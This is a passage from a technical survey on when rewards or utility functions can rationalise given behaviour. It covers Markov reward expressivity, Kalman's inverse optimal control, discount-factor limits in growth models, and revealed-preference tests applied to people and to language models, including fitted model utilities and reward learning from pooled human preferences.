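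The published version needs two small corrections. As printed, ε has no largest value whenever a solution exists, because multiplying all the rewards by ten also multiplies ε by ten. Restricting the rewards to the range from −1 to 1 fixes this without changing whether a solution exists. The stated limit on the size of the fringe, the number of actions times the number of acceptable policies, also leaves out the number of states. With four states and three actions, a single acceptable policy has eight neighbours, but the stated limit is three. With both corrections, the running time still grows only polynomially with the size of the input.

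That input, however, is a list of acceptable policies, which can be enormous. "Never mop the hall" is a short instruction, but in a house with thirty rooms and two actions it allows more than 500 million policies. The procedure is fast relative to the length of the list, but that doesn't reduce the work of writing the list out.

The rewards must also be free to take any numerical value. Abel and colleagues prove that if each reward must be 0 or 1, deciding whether some reward function satisfies a given list of comparisons between policies is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. The proof encodes a logic puzzle by turning each statement and its negation into two final states, where a reward of 1 stands for "true". An action that leads to each of these states with probability one half must be better than a sure 0 and worse than a sure 1, so exactly one of the two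 states has a reward of 1. Other comparisons express the conditions of the puzzle.

The linear program extends easily to several environments that share the same states and actions. The designer pools their constraints and looks for one reward that satisfies them all. For the robot whose levers are wired differently in two buildings, the pooled constraints have no solution when the reward depends only on the state.

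### How often a reward exists

Abel and colleagues used their procedure to test whether such failures are rare. Their standard environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and randomly chosen transitions, and the acceptable sets usually contained two policies. They varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets and recorded the fraction that a Markov reward could realise.

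That fraction was below one in nearly every setting. It fell as the sets grew larger and, most noticeably, as the acceptable policies became less alike. This fits the rule about combinations. An environment with four states and three actions has 81 deterministic policies, which form 3,240 pairs. If every policy can reach every state, a pair is realisable exactly when its two policies differ in only one state. That holds for 324 pairs, or one in ten.

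The authors conclude that inexpressible tasks are not just contrived corner cases. This is clearly true for randomly drawn sets, but designers do not choose their tasks at random. The task "Never mop the hall" allows a huge number of policies, yet it is easy to express because it restricts each state separately. The authors also caution that the trends may depend on the environments they chose.

Another experiment tested whether an agent can learn from a reward that the procedure designs. The environment was a textbook grid, four squares by three, with a wall, a goal and a fire. On 35% of moves, the agent slipped at right angles to its chosen direction. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Under them, an agent next to the fire chose a direction that could not lead into it and waited for a slip to carry the agent onwards. Abel and colleagues trained a standard learning algorithm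 for 250 episodes of ten steps each, and repeated the training 50 times.

With the designed reward, the agent quickly learned one of the two acceptable policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it ended up slightly further from those policies. This shows that the designed reward is usable, but the comparison was bound to favour it, because the score measured closeness to the policies that the procedure had used to build the reward. The authors say that neither reward is necessarily better, because they convey different objectives.

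### Several rewards with thresholds

A designer can express more tasks by using several rewards and requiring a policy's value only to reach a threshold under each. Miura (2023) defines acceptable policies this way in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, so an acceptable policy need not be optimal for any of the rewards. He also lets the designer leave some policies unclassified and include policies that choose actions at random.

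In the cleaning example, the first reward can give 1 point for mopping and the second −1, with thresholds of 2 and −8, so the discounted total of mopping must lie between 2 and 8. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is about 5.3 for a robot that mops only the hall, about 4.7 for one that mops only the kitchen, 0 for one that mops neither and 10 for one that mops both. Only the first two policies, which are the acceptable ones, meet both thresholds.

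Miura gives an exact condition for when this approach works. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its discounted visits to each state and action. A reward with a threshold defines a plane that divides the space in two, and several such planes enclose a region with flat sides. G is the set of points for the acceptable policies, B is the set for the unacceptable ones, and conv(G) is the set of all weighted averages of points in G.

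- One reward and threshold are enough exactly when conv(G) and conv(B) do not overlap.
- Some number of rewards and thresholds is enough exactly when conv(G) contains no point of B. The number needed is then at most the number of unacceptable policies.

The cleaning robot fails the first condition, because the point halfway between the two acceptable policies is also halfway between the two unacceptable ones. It satisfies the second, as does every task that involves only deterministic policies, provided that no acceptable policy has the same visits as an unacceptable one. This is because each deterministic policy is a corner of the region of attainable points, and a corner is never an average of other points in the region.

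But suppose the robot randomises, tossing a coin on every visit to decide whether to sweep or mop. Its expected visits are the average of those of the two acceptable policies, so it passes every threshold that they both pass. The owner may find this policy unacceptable because it often mops the same room that it swept last time, but they can't exclude it with any number of Markov rewards.

Miura also notes a link to the independence axiom. Under that axiom, an owner who prefers each acceptable policy to each unacceptable one should also prefer a coin toss between the two acceptable policies to a coin toss between the two unacceptable ones. But both tosses lead to the same expected visits. The owner's preferences violate the axiom only if outcomes consist only of expected visits. If outcomes are whole histories, the tosses lead to different lotteries, and the preferences are consistent.

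### Rewards with memory and other formalisms

A reward with a little memory can express the owner's task by giving the robot 1 point whenever its action differs from its previous one. The two acceptable policies earn a point at every step after the first, and the two unacceptable policies never earn any. Researchers call a reward with a finite memory of this kind a *reward machine*.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* compares such alternatives by the policy rankings they can express. One formalism is at least as expressive as another only if, in every environment, it can express every ranking that the other can. The rankings must cover all policies, including randomised ones, because training often fails to find an optimal policy, and the objective must then guide the choice among the rest.

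The paper singles out five formalisms, and proves that each can express a task that the other four cannot:

- reward machines;
- linear temporal logic, which scores a policy by the probability that a formula such as "always alternate between sweeping and mopping" is true of the whole history;
- the long-run average of a Markov reward;
- a non-linear function of a policy's expected total reward;
- a Markov reward with an added term that depends on the policy's action probabilities, such as a bonus for randomness.

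So a designer can't just pick the most expressive of the five. Some of the seventeen formalisms can express everything these five can, but the authors suspect that they are all impractical to optimise. They also point out that many methods for learning a reward from human feedback assume a Markov reward. If a person's aim resembles the owner's, such a method won't find a reward that captures it, however much feedback it gets.

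### Utilities over several objectives

When a utility function is non-linear, the ranking of policies can depend on whether the function is applied to the expected total or to the total of each history before averaging. In the cleaning example with a discount factor of 0.5, suppose each policy is scored by −(m − 1)², where m is the discounted total of mopping. The acceptable policies have m = 4/3 and m = 2/3, so both score −1/9. The unacceptable ones have m = 2 and m = 0, so both score −1. The robot that tosses a coin on every visit has an expected total of 1. If the function is applied to that expected total, the robot scores 0 and beats the acceptable policies. If the function is applied to each history's total and the results are then averaged, the robot scores −1/3, which is worse than the acceptable policies.

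Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, studies both the utility of the average and the average of the utilities for agents with several rewards. He recommends the first for repeated activities, such as a commuter's daily drive, and the second for one-off decisions, such as a choice of medical treatment. Only the second is expected utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. He starts from a given utility function and asks whether any policy is optimal for it.

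Some utility functions have no optimal policy. Suppose an agent chooses once between an action that gives (1, 0) and one that gives (0, 1), where (x, y) are the amounts of two rewards. Its utility is x/2 + y, plus a bonus of 1 if x is above zero, applied to the expected amounts. If the agent takes the first action with probability p, it gets 2 − p/2 when p is positive, but only 1 when p is zero. It can always do better by making a positive p smaller, but it loses the bonus if p reaches zero, so no policy is optimal. Rodriguez-Soto proves that when utility applies to expected amounts, then for any given starting state, a continuous utility function has an optimal policy, though that policy may have to randomise.

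A different problem remains even for smooth functions, because there may be no policy that is optimal from every state. Suppose an agent collects (1, 0) at the first step and chooses between (2, 20) and (3, 1) at the second, with no discounting. The utility of a total reward (x, y) is √(x² + 1) + y/20. From the start, the possible totals are (3, 20) and (4, 1), with utilities of about 4.16 and 4.17, so the agent should plan to take (3, 1). If it evaluates the second step alone when it gets there, the utilities are about 3.24 and 3.21, so it should take (2, 20). No policy, even a randomised one, is optimal from both states.

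This conflict can't arise with a single Markov reward. Rodriguez-Soto shows that, for the utility of the average, it also can't arise if the utility is a strictly increasing function of a weighted sum of the rewards. But such a utility has the same optimal policies as the weighted sum, which is itself a Markov reward, so it doesn't let a designer make any new set of policies optimal.

He then asks which preferences have a utility function with the same best policies. Matching the best policies is easier than matching the whole ranking. Suppose an agent cares about x first and uses y only to break ties, and its three actions give (x, y) values of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The utility 10x + y is highest for the third action, which is also the agent's favorite. But it is higher for an expected (0.999, 1) than for (1, 0), although the agent prefers (1, 0) for its higher x.

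Under Rodriguez-Soto's theorem, a utility function whose best policies match the preferences exists whenever the preferences are complete and transitive and some policy is best in each state. For the utility of the average, the proof uses a construction much like the action-matching reward. It assigns positive numbers to the best attainable averages, in order of preference, and zero to every other average.

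The theorem is also stated for the average of the utilities, but that version is false. In the choice between (1, 0) and (0, 1), an agent might prefer an even chance of the two to every other policy, and this preference can meet all the theorem's conditions. But a random choice between two actions maximises expected utility only if the two are equally good, in which case every policy is optimal. The proof assigns a number to each lottery separately, even though the utilities of the outcomes already determine the expected utility of every lottery over them.

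## Inverse problems in control theory and economic growth

Every policy is optimal for some Markov reward, so admitting all Markov rewards excludes only certain sets of policies, never an individual policy. Narrower sets of candidate utility functions, such as rewards that depend only on the state, can exclude individual plans. Control theorists and growth economists have worked out, in some cases exactly, which plans two such sets exclude.

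### Kalman's question

Control theory is the mathematics of how to steer systems such as aircraft and chemical plants. In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked when a given linear control rule is optimal for some quadratic cost. A cost is a utility with its sign reversed, so the optimal rule is the one with the lowest total cost.

Let x measure how far a system is from its target, such as how far a balanced pole leans to one side. Without correction, x grows at a rate equal to x. A controller adds a correction v, so that x changes at the rate x + v. The controller sets v = −kx, where k is called the *gain*. Then x changes at the rate (1 − k)x, so any k above 1 brings x back towards zero, or *stabilises* the system.

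The question is trivial if we allow every cost. The cost (v + kx)² is zero when the controller follows the rule and positive otherwise. This is another form of the action-matching reward, and it can make any rule optimal, including rules that let the pole fall over.

Kalman's question becomes interesting when the cost must have the form qx² + rv², added up over all future time, with q not negative and r positive. Here q is the charge for being off target and r is the charge for effort. The optimal stabilising gain is then

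k = 1 + √(1 + q/r).

A gain of 3 is optimal when q = 3r. A gain of k = 1.5 stabilises the system but is not optimal for any of these costs, because the formula never gives a gain below 2.

To see where the limit comes from, we can expand the trivial cost. Since x² changes at the rate 2x(x + v),

r(v + kx)² = rk(k − 2)x² + rv² + rk × (rate of change of x²).

The last term integrates to −rk times the initial value of x² over all future time, for every control that brings x to zero. It therefore doesn't affect which control is best, just as reward shaping doesn't change the best policy. Dropping it leaves a cost of the required form with q = rk(k − 2). This gives q = 3r for k = 3, but q = −0.75r for k = 1.5, which would reward the controller for staying away from the target.

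There is also a more intuitive reason to reject k = 1.5. These are the totals when x starts at 1:

| Gain | Total of x² | Total of v² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

A gain of 2 gives less total error than a gain of 1.5 and uses less total effort, because the lower gain takes so long to correct the error. So k = 1.5 is dominated, whereas among gains of 2 or more, reducing the error takes more effort. Apart from scale, Kalman's costs are weighted averages of total error and total effort.

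The gain k = 2 is optimal only when q = 0, so it qualifies only if the definition allows q = 0. *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024) uses a stricter definition, in which a meaningful cost must penalize both the state and the control at least in proportion to their squares. This requires a positive q and excludes k = 2.

### Systems with several variables

Most systems need more than one number to describe them. The state x is then a list of numbers that changes at the rate Ax + Bv, where A and B are matrices, and the rule is v = −Kx. Suppose there is a single control v, and that it can steer the state anywhere. A stabilising rule is then optimal for some quadratic cost, with no negative charge for any state, exactly when

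|1 + K(iωI − A)⁻¹B| ≥ 1 for every real number ω.

The expression (iωI − A)⁻¹B describes how the state responds to a control that oscillates at frequency ω. If the left-hand side is below 1 at some frequency, feedback makes the system more sensitive to errors at that frequency. An optimal rule never does this. For the leaning pole, the square of the left-hand side is (ω² + (k − 1)²)/(ω² + 1). Among stabilising gains, this is at least 1 exactly when k ≥ 2, which agrees with the direct calculation.

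Another example is a controller that sets a cart's acceleration along a track to −k₁ × position − k₂ × velocity. If the gains k₁ and k₂ are both positive, the cart comes to rest at position zero. The frequency condition reduces to k₂² ≥ 2k₁, so if k₁ = 1, k₂ must be at least √2, or about 1.41. With both gains equal to 1, the cart still comes to rest at zero, but it overshoots too much for the controller to be optimal for any admitted cost.

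The tank study summarises Kalman's answer using a *Lyapunov matrix*, a matrix P for which xᵀPx falls as the controlled system moves. A rule is optimal when K is the transpose of B multiplied by such a matrix. This condition is too weak as stated, because for the pole P is k, and kx² falls whenever k is above 1. The condition is exact if xᵀPx must also fall at least as fast as the cost of effort accumulates, with r set to 1. For the pole, that means 2k(k − 1) ≥ k², or k ≥ 2.

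Later work lets a computer check whether a suitable cost exists. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) considers gains that vary over time and proves that such a cost exists exactly when a *linear matrix inequality* has a solution. This kind of inequality requires a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns to have no negative eigenvalues, and standard software can test whether it has a solution. For the pole, with r = 1 and a fixed deadline, the expression k² − 2k − (rate of change of k) must equal the same non-negative number q at all times. A constant gain of 1.5 still fails. But when q = 3 and there is no penalty on the final state, the optimal gain starts near 3 if the deadline is distant and falls to 0 by the deadline, passing through 1.5 on the way. We can therefore infer very little from the gain at a single moment, but its whole path can determine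 q.

Another option is to allow negative q. The gain of 1.5 is then optimal for v² − 0.75x² if the controller must bring x to zero. Without that requirement, no optimal control exists, because the controller can let x grow and reduce the total cost without limit. Even with a deadline, if there is no requirement or cost on the final x, an optimum exists only when the deadline is less than about 1.1 time units away. *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems* (2022) allows costs of this kind, so it has to establish which of them have an optimal control before inferring a cost from data.

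Much of this literature has moved away from Kalman's question. *Inverse stochastic optimal controls* (2020), which traces the subject from Kalman to Ng and Russell, takes controls known to be optimal and estimates an unknown penalty parameter from them. Such an estimate is useful only if the assumed form of the cost is right.

### Any smooth rule for accumulating capital

Economists ask a similar question about a planner who has capital x and chooses the amount y to have in the next period. The planner's utility u(x, y) depends on both amounts, because capital carried forward cannot be consumed now. The planner maximises the discounted sum of these utilities, and a lower discount factor ρ means more impatience. A rule h sets y = h(x).

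Sorger (2008), in *Some notes on discount factor restrictions for dynamic optimization problems*, sets out the usual assumptions for a single type of capital:

- The possible amounts of capital form a closed, bounded interval.
- The feasible moves from x to y form a closed convex set, and every x has at least one feasible move.
- The function u is continuous and *concave*, which means that the average of two moves is worth at least the average of their utilities.
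- V(x), the highest total attainable from x, is strictly concave.

Despite these restrictions, any twice differentiable rule is optimal for some growth model if the discount factor is small enough, as Boldrin and Montrucchio proved in *On the indeterminacy of capital accumulation paths* (1986). This includes chaotic rules such as h(x) = 4x(1 − x), for capital x between 0 and 1. Under this rule, two economies that start with 0.300 and 0.301 units of capital have about 0.45 and 0.72 units after eight periods.

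We can construct a utility function for such a rule by choosing V first and adding a penalty for departing from the rule:

u(x, y) = V(x) − ρV(y) − (y − h(x))².

This has the same structure as the formula for all the rewards that rationalise a policy. The planner chooses y to maximise u(x, y) + ρV(y), which equals V(x) − (y − h(x))², so h(x) is the best choice for any V. The remaining task is to choose a V that makes u concave. For the chaotic rule, V(x) = 60x − 8x² works with a discount factor of 0.04, and gives

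u(x, y) = 60x − 2.4y − 8x² + 0.32y² − (y − 4x(1 − x))².

This function would look ordinary to an economist because it is concave, increases with the planner's current capital, and decreases with the amount set aside for later.

The construction also shows why the planner has to be impatient. Since V is concave, the term −ρV(y) is convex, with curvature proportional to ρ. In the example it contributes 0.32y², which the squared penalty can offset. With the same V, u stops being concave once ρ exceeds 1/24. For other smooth rules, we can give V enough curvature to outweigh that of h, and then choose ρ small enough to keep u concave. Boldrin and Montrucchio use *α-concavity*, a measure of how much curvature a concave function can lose and still be concave, in their construction and derive bounds on the discount factors for which it works.

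Economists have since extended the result to models with random shocks. An observer who knows only that a planner maximises a concave utility cannot rule out any smooth pattern of accumulation, because the planner might be very impatient.

### Limits on the discount factor

If impatience is limited, assuming optimality does rule out some behaviour. The best-known example is a cycle of period three, in which capital passes through three different amounts and returns to the first. The chaotic rule has such a cycle, which runs from about 0.188 to 0.611 to 0.950 and back.

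In 1994, Sorger proved in *Period Three Implies Heavy Discounting* that a cycle of period three requires a discount rate above 82%, or a discount factor below about 0.55. Other economists had examples with discount factors around 0.36, so the exact limit lay between the two. Tapan Mitra found it in 1996, as did Nishimura and Yano in *On the least upper bound of discount factors…*. The discount factor must be below (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382, and such cycles exist for discount factors as close to that limit as we like. Sorger confirms the figure for every problem that satisfies the four assumptions above.

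The proof compares two planners with different amounts of capital. A third planner who starts halfway between them can always follow the average of their plans, and because u is concave, this yields at least the average of their utilities in each period. The extra value of starting halfway, compared with the average value of the two starting points, is therefore at least ρ times the same quantity one period later. For amounts on a cycle, Sorger derives a related inequality. Let p(x) be the slope of V at x, or a suitable choice of slope if V has a kink there, and let

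D(x, x′) = (p(x) − p(x′))(x′ − x).

This is positive for any two different amounts, because the slope of V falls as capital rises. D can grow by a factor of at most 1/ρ from one period to the next.

Now suppose capital moves from a to b to c and back to a, with a < b < c. The pair (a, b) becomes (b, c) in the next period, and (b, c) becomes (c, a). So D(a, b) ≥ ρD(b, c) and D(b, c) ≥ ρD(a, c). Let s be the fraction of the distance from a to c that lies between a and b, and let t be the fraction of the fall in slope that occurs there. Then D(a, b) is st times D(a, c), and D(b, c) is (1 − s)(1 − t) times D(a, c). The two inequalities therefore imply

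√((1 − s)(1 − t)) ≥ √ρ and √(st) ≥ ρ.

The square root of a product of two non-negative numbers is never more than their average, so the two left-hand sides add up to at most 1. Hence ρ + √ρ ≤ 1, which gives ρ ≤ 0.382. A cycle in the opposite direction leads to the same result. According to the 1996 papers, the inequality is in fact strict, and no smaller upper limit would be correct.

Whether 0.382 is implausibly low depends on the length of a period. A planner with an annual discount factor of 0.96 has a per-period factor below 0.382 only if each period lasts at least 24 years. The result therefore makes a three-year cycle very hard to explain as the choice of such a planner, but it doesn't exclude a cycle in which each step takes a generation.

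For other cycles, the limit on the discount factor depends on the period and can also depend on the order in which capital visits the amounts. Mitra showed in 1998 that an odd period longer than one requires a discount factor below about 0.71, and a period of six requires one below about 0.84, though neither bound is the best possible. Periods that are powers of two have no general limit, since Sorger proves that such cycles can be optimal for discount factors arbitrarily close to 1. Some orders still impose one. With four amounts numbered from lowest to highest, the cycle 1, 2, 3, 4 requires a discount factor of at most about 0.296, and the cycle 1, 2, 4, 3 requires one of at most about 0.172. The cycle 1, 3, 2, 4, which alternates between the lower and the upper pair, has no such restriction.

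For the chaotic rule, the limit also depends on what we assume about V. The three-cycle excludes discount factors of 0.382 or more. A 1999 theorem of Mitra and Sorger guarantees a suitable utility for discount factors up to 1/L², where L is the steepest slope of the rule. Here L is 4, so this covers factors up to 1/16, somewhat further than the simple construction above. If V has a continuous second derivative that is negative at zero capital, 1/16 is also the upper limit. Near zero, the rule multiplies the difference between two amounts by four each period. The extra value of starting halfway between them grows with the square of that difference, so it is multiplied by sixteen. Since it can grow by a factor of at most 1/ρ, ρ cannot exceed 1/16.

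### Impatience in Kalman's problem

Discounting has a similar effect on the leaning pole. Suppose a cost incurred at time t is weighted by e^(−δt), where δ is the discount rate. The earlier expansion then gives q = rk(k − 2 + δ), so the lowest gain that a cost of Kalman's form can rationalise falls from 2 to 2 − δ. With δ = 1, a gain of 1.5 is optimal for q = 0.75r. With δ above 1.5, a gain of 0.5 is optimal for some positive q, although the lean then keeps growing for as long as the linear equation holds.

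| Admitted costs | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cost | Optimal | Optimal | Optimal |
| qx² + rv², any q, x must return to zero | Optimal | Optimal | Optimal |
| The same, with q ≥ 0 | Never | Optimal | Optimal |
| The same, with q > 0 | Never | Never | Optimal |
| qx² + rv², q > 0, discounted with δ = 1 | Optimal | Optimal | Optimal |

"Optimal" here means optimal for at least one cost in the row. The rule and the system are the same throughout each column, so whether the rule is optimal depends only on which costs the row admits.

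That choice needs support from outside the theorem. An engineer can justify a non-negative q because nobody wants the pole to lean. An economist who uses the limit of 0.382 needs evidence about the planner's impatience other than the cycle itself. Details of the technology can narrow the candidate set further. *Exact parametric restrictions for 3-cycles in the RSS model* (Deng, Khan and Mitra, 2020) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a three-cycle in a particular two-sector growth model. These conditions involve labour productivity and capital depreciation as well as the discount factor, so a planner impatient enough to satisfy the general limit may still have no reason to follow such a cycle in that model.

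## Tests on choice data from people and language models

Kalman's condition and the limits on impatience apply to complete rules, but real data contain much less information, such as a list of what someone bought at a few different prices. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat found the exact condition under which a finite list of purchases fits some utility function that rises with consumption.

### Two weeks of shopping

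Suppose two shoppers, Ada and Bill, each spend £10 a week on fruit. In week 1 an apple costs £1 and a pear costs £2, and in week 2 the prices are reversed.

| Shopper | Week 1 basket | Week 2 basket | Week 2 basket at week 1 prices | Week 1 basket at week 2 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 6 apples, 2 pears | 4 apples, 2 pears | £8 | £14 |
| Bill | 2 apples, 4 pears | 4 apples, 2 pears | £8 | £8 |

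In each week, Bill could have bought the other week's basket and spent the remaining £2 on more fruit. If more fruit is better, each basket must have a higher utility than the other, which is impossible, so no utility function that rises with consumption fits both purchases.

Ada's purchases imply only that she prefers her first basket to her second, since she couldn't afford the first in week 2. For a apples and b pears, one utility function that fits her purchases is the smaller of a + 2b + 3 and 2a + b. Everything she can afford in week 1 has a + 2b ≤ 10, so its utility is at most 13, which her basket reaches. In week 2 the highest utility she can afford is 10, and her basket reaches that too.

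Economists say that a basket is *revealed preferred* to another if the shopper bought the first when the second cost no more, or if a chain of such purchases links them. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, forbids one kind of cycle: if x is revealed preferred to y, the shopper must never have bought y when x was strictly cheaper. Afriat's theorem, as Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, presents it, shows that three conditions are equivalent:

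- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers u and λ for each purchase, with every λ positive, such that uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of basket s at prices t − cost of basket t at prices t) for every pair of purchases s and t.
- A continuous, increasing and concave utility function makes every purchase optimal.

The second condition is a list of linear inequalities, which a computer can check quickly. A solution to them also gives a utility function. For Ada, u₁ = 13, u₂ = 10 and both λs equal to 1 satisfy the inequalities. Each purchase then gives a linear function, uₜ + λₜ × (cost of the new basket at prices t − cost of basket t), and the utility function above is the smaller of the two. Many other utility functions would fit her purchases equally well.

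The theorem needs some condition like "more is better", because a constant utility function would fit Bill's purchases and everyone else's.

### What concavity and expected utility exclude

Requiring the function to be continuous and concave excludes no further data. A shopper whose utility is a² + b², which isn't concave, always spends all her money on the cheaper fruit. Someone with the concave utility a + b could make the same purchases at any prices, so no list of her purchases would show which utility she has. More generally, if a shopper's tastes favour extremes over some range of baskets, she never buys a basket in the middle of that range, whatever the prices. We can raise the utility of those baskets until the function is concave, and everything she did buy remains optimal.

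Narrower families of utility functions do exclude some choice data. Suppose an agent buys rain claims, which each pay £1 if it rains tomorrow, and dry claims, which each pay £1 if it stays dry. On one occasion rain claims cost twice as much as dry claims, and she buys 6 rain claims and 5 dry claims. On another, the prices are equal, her budget is much smaller, and she buys 1 rain claim and 2 dry claims. These purchases satisfy GARP because she could not have afforded the larger bundle the second time.

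But no expected utility with a concave function of money fits her choices. With such a function, an extra pound is worth no more to her in the state where she already has more. She would therefore hold more rain claims at double the price only if she thought rain was at least twice as likely as dry weather, and more dry claims at equal prices only if she thought rain was no more likely than dry weather. Andrews describes a 2015 theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, under which choices fit this family exactly when the product of price ratios along certain balanced lists of comparisons never exceeds 1, and here the product is 2.

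### Near misses and easy tests

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so researchers usually report how badly data fail it, using Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI). For a given fraction e, a purchase counts as evidence of preference only over baskets that cost at most e times what the shopper spent. The CCEI is the upper limit of the values of e at which no forbidden cycles remain. Each of Bill's baskets costs 80% of his budget at the other week's prices, so his CCEI is 0.8. Ada's is 1.

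An index of 1 doesn't guarantee that GARP holds. If Bill's week 1 basket had cost exactly £10 in week 2, the cycle would remain, but any e below 1 would remove it. Andrews proves that such coincidences have probability zero when prices are drawn randomly and choices use up the whole budget. Indices based on how much money a trader could extract from the shopper also avoid the problem, but they can jump when a choice changes slightly.

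A high score also means little if random choices would usually score as high. If Bill split his £10 at random each week, with every split equally likely, his week 1 basket would be strictly affordable in week 2 with probability 1/3, and his week 2 basket would be strictly affordable in week 1 with the same probability. He would fail only if both happened, so he would pass with probability 8/9. If his income had doubled with prices unchanged, he couldn't have failed. In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed judging such tests by how often random choices fail them, and this is now a standard check.

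### Budget tests on language models

In 2023 Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, a now obsolete language model, budget problems about risk, time, sharing with others, and food. Its average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than for people in comparable experiments.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated two of these tasks on four later models. In the risk task, the model divided 100 points between two accounts with different exchange rates, and each account had an even chance of being the one that paid out. In the social task, it divided the points between itself and another participant. Each simulation had 25 rounds with different exchange rates, and each model went through 100 simulations. These were the average CCEIs:

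| Chooser | Risk | Social |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| People, range of averages across earlier studies | 0.881–0.980 | 0.860–0.967 |

Simulated agents that chose at random scored significantly lower than all four models, so the test had some power. The two smaller models became less consistent when they had to answer all 25 questions at once or pick from a list of 21 allocations. Assigning personas, such as a gender or an occupation, made no significant difference, but Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which expert personas substantially reduced compliance with GARP.

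A subject can get a perfect score in the risk task simply by putting all the points in the account with the better rate, because this maximises the expected payoff. Andrews also points out that much harder tests are possible than tasks with only two goods and few budgets, and that they are cheap to run on language models. Direct tests of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms have given worse results. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations, though fewer in models that did more reasoning before they answered.

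### Utility Engineering

In *Utility Engineering*, the best-known attempt to fit utilities to language models, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 models and asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and, for most experiments, asked each question ten times.

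Since the answers varied, they fitted a *Thurstonian* model, in which each outcome's utility is drawn from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the first about 84% of the time. The fitting procedure looks for the means and variances that best match the observed frequencies. Mazeika and colleagues then checked how well these numbers predicted comparisons that they had left out of the fit.

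Prediction improved steadily with the models' capability, as measured by scores on a general knowledge test. Cyclic choices among three outcomes became rarer and fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from independent coin tosses. In more capable models, the utility fitted to a lottery was also closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

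One criticism is that such answers depend on the wording of the question. *Utility Engineering* tested this and found that fitted utilities for GPT-4o and its smaller version correlated strongly across seven languages, altered punctuation, rephrased questions, different option labels, and long software logs placed before the question. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two studies with less reassuring results. A 2025 study by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that scores for models' cultural alignment were highly unstable across formats and phrasings, and Shu and colleagues found that reversing the order of the options, or negating a statement, made responses less consistent. Neither study measured preferences over the 500 outcomes, so they don't refute the fitted utilities, but they show that the problem is not confined to badly written prompts.

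The order of the options is a more direct problem. When GPT-4o had no strong preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question forces a choice. For example, GPT-4o consistently chose a car over $1,000 and $10,000 over the car, but when the amount was $3,000 it answered "A" in both orders. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into an even split and markedly improves the fit.

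The car example is good evidence that the model's choices depend on the outcomes. The improved fit is weaker evidence for indifference, because averaging over the two orders would also cancel a simple bias towards one letter. Either way, the fitted utilities describe an average over both orders, whereas a user's question comes in only one.

The basic result also holds for newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven of them, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, for outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The 28 fits predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and 88.9% at worst. The paper then used the resulting rankings in behavioural experiments and, as its title indicates, reports a gap between the models' stated preferences and their behaviour.

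Models do worse when researchers ask for amounts. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If the answer is £30 for one item and £20 for another, swapping the second for the first should be worth £10. They conclude that no single utility function faithfully summarises the answers. Models can still be highly accurate on pairwise choices, because those mostly test the order of the utilities. A model that values the swap at £5 still ranks the two items correctly, even though it misjudges the difference between them.

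### Pooled preferences that fit no reward

Developers use similar comparisons to train language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits a reward function to their judgements. The usual Bradley-Terry model assumes that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference between their rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this assumption is stricter than GARP.

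A single reward function may not fit pooled preferences even when each person is consistent. Suppose three people rank three responses as 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Two of the three prefer response 1 to response 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use pooled preferences with these probabilities to show that no reward fits. A probability of 2/3 means log-odds of log 2, so the three reward differences would have to add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. But reward differences around a cycle always add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward and so predicts a probability of 1/2 for every comparison.

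A reward function can also fail because its inputs don't distinguish between responses. Reward models score a list of features computed from each response. In the same example, Dong and colleagues give responses 1, 2 and 3 the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the reward depends only on the first feature, responses 1 and 3 get the same reward, although people prefer 3 to 1 two thirds of the time. This would happen even if everyone ranked the responses 3-1-2, so the failure is not caused by cycles.

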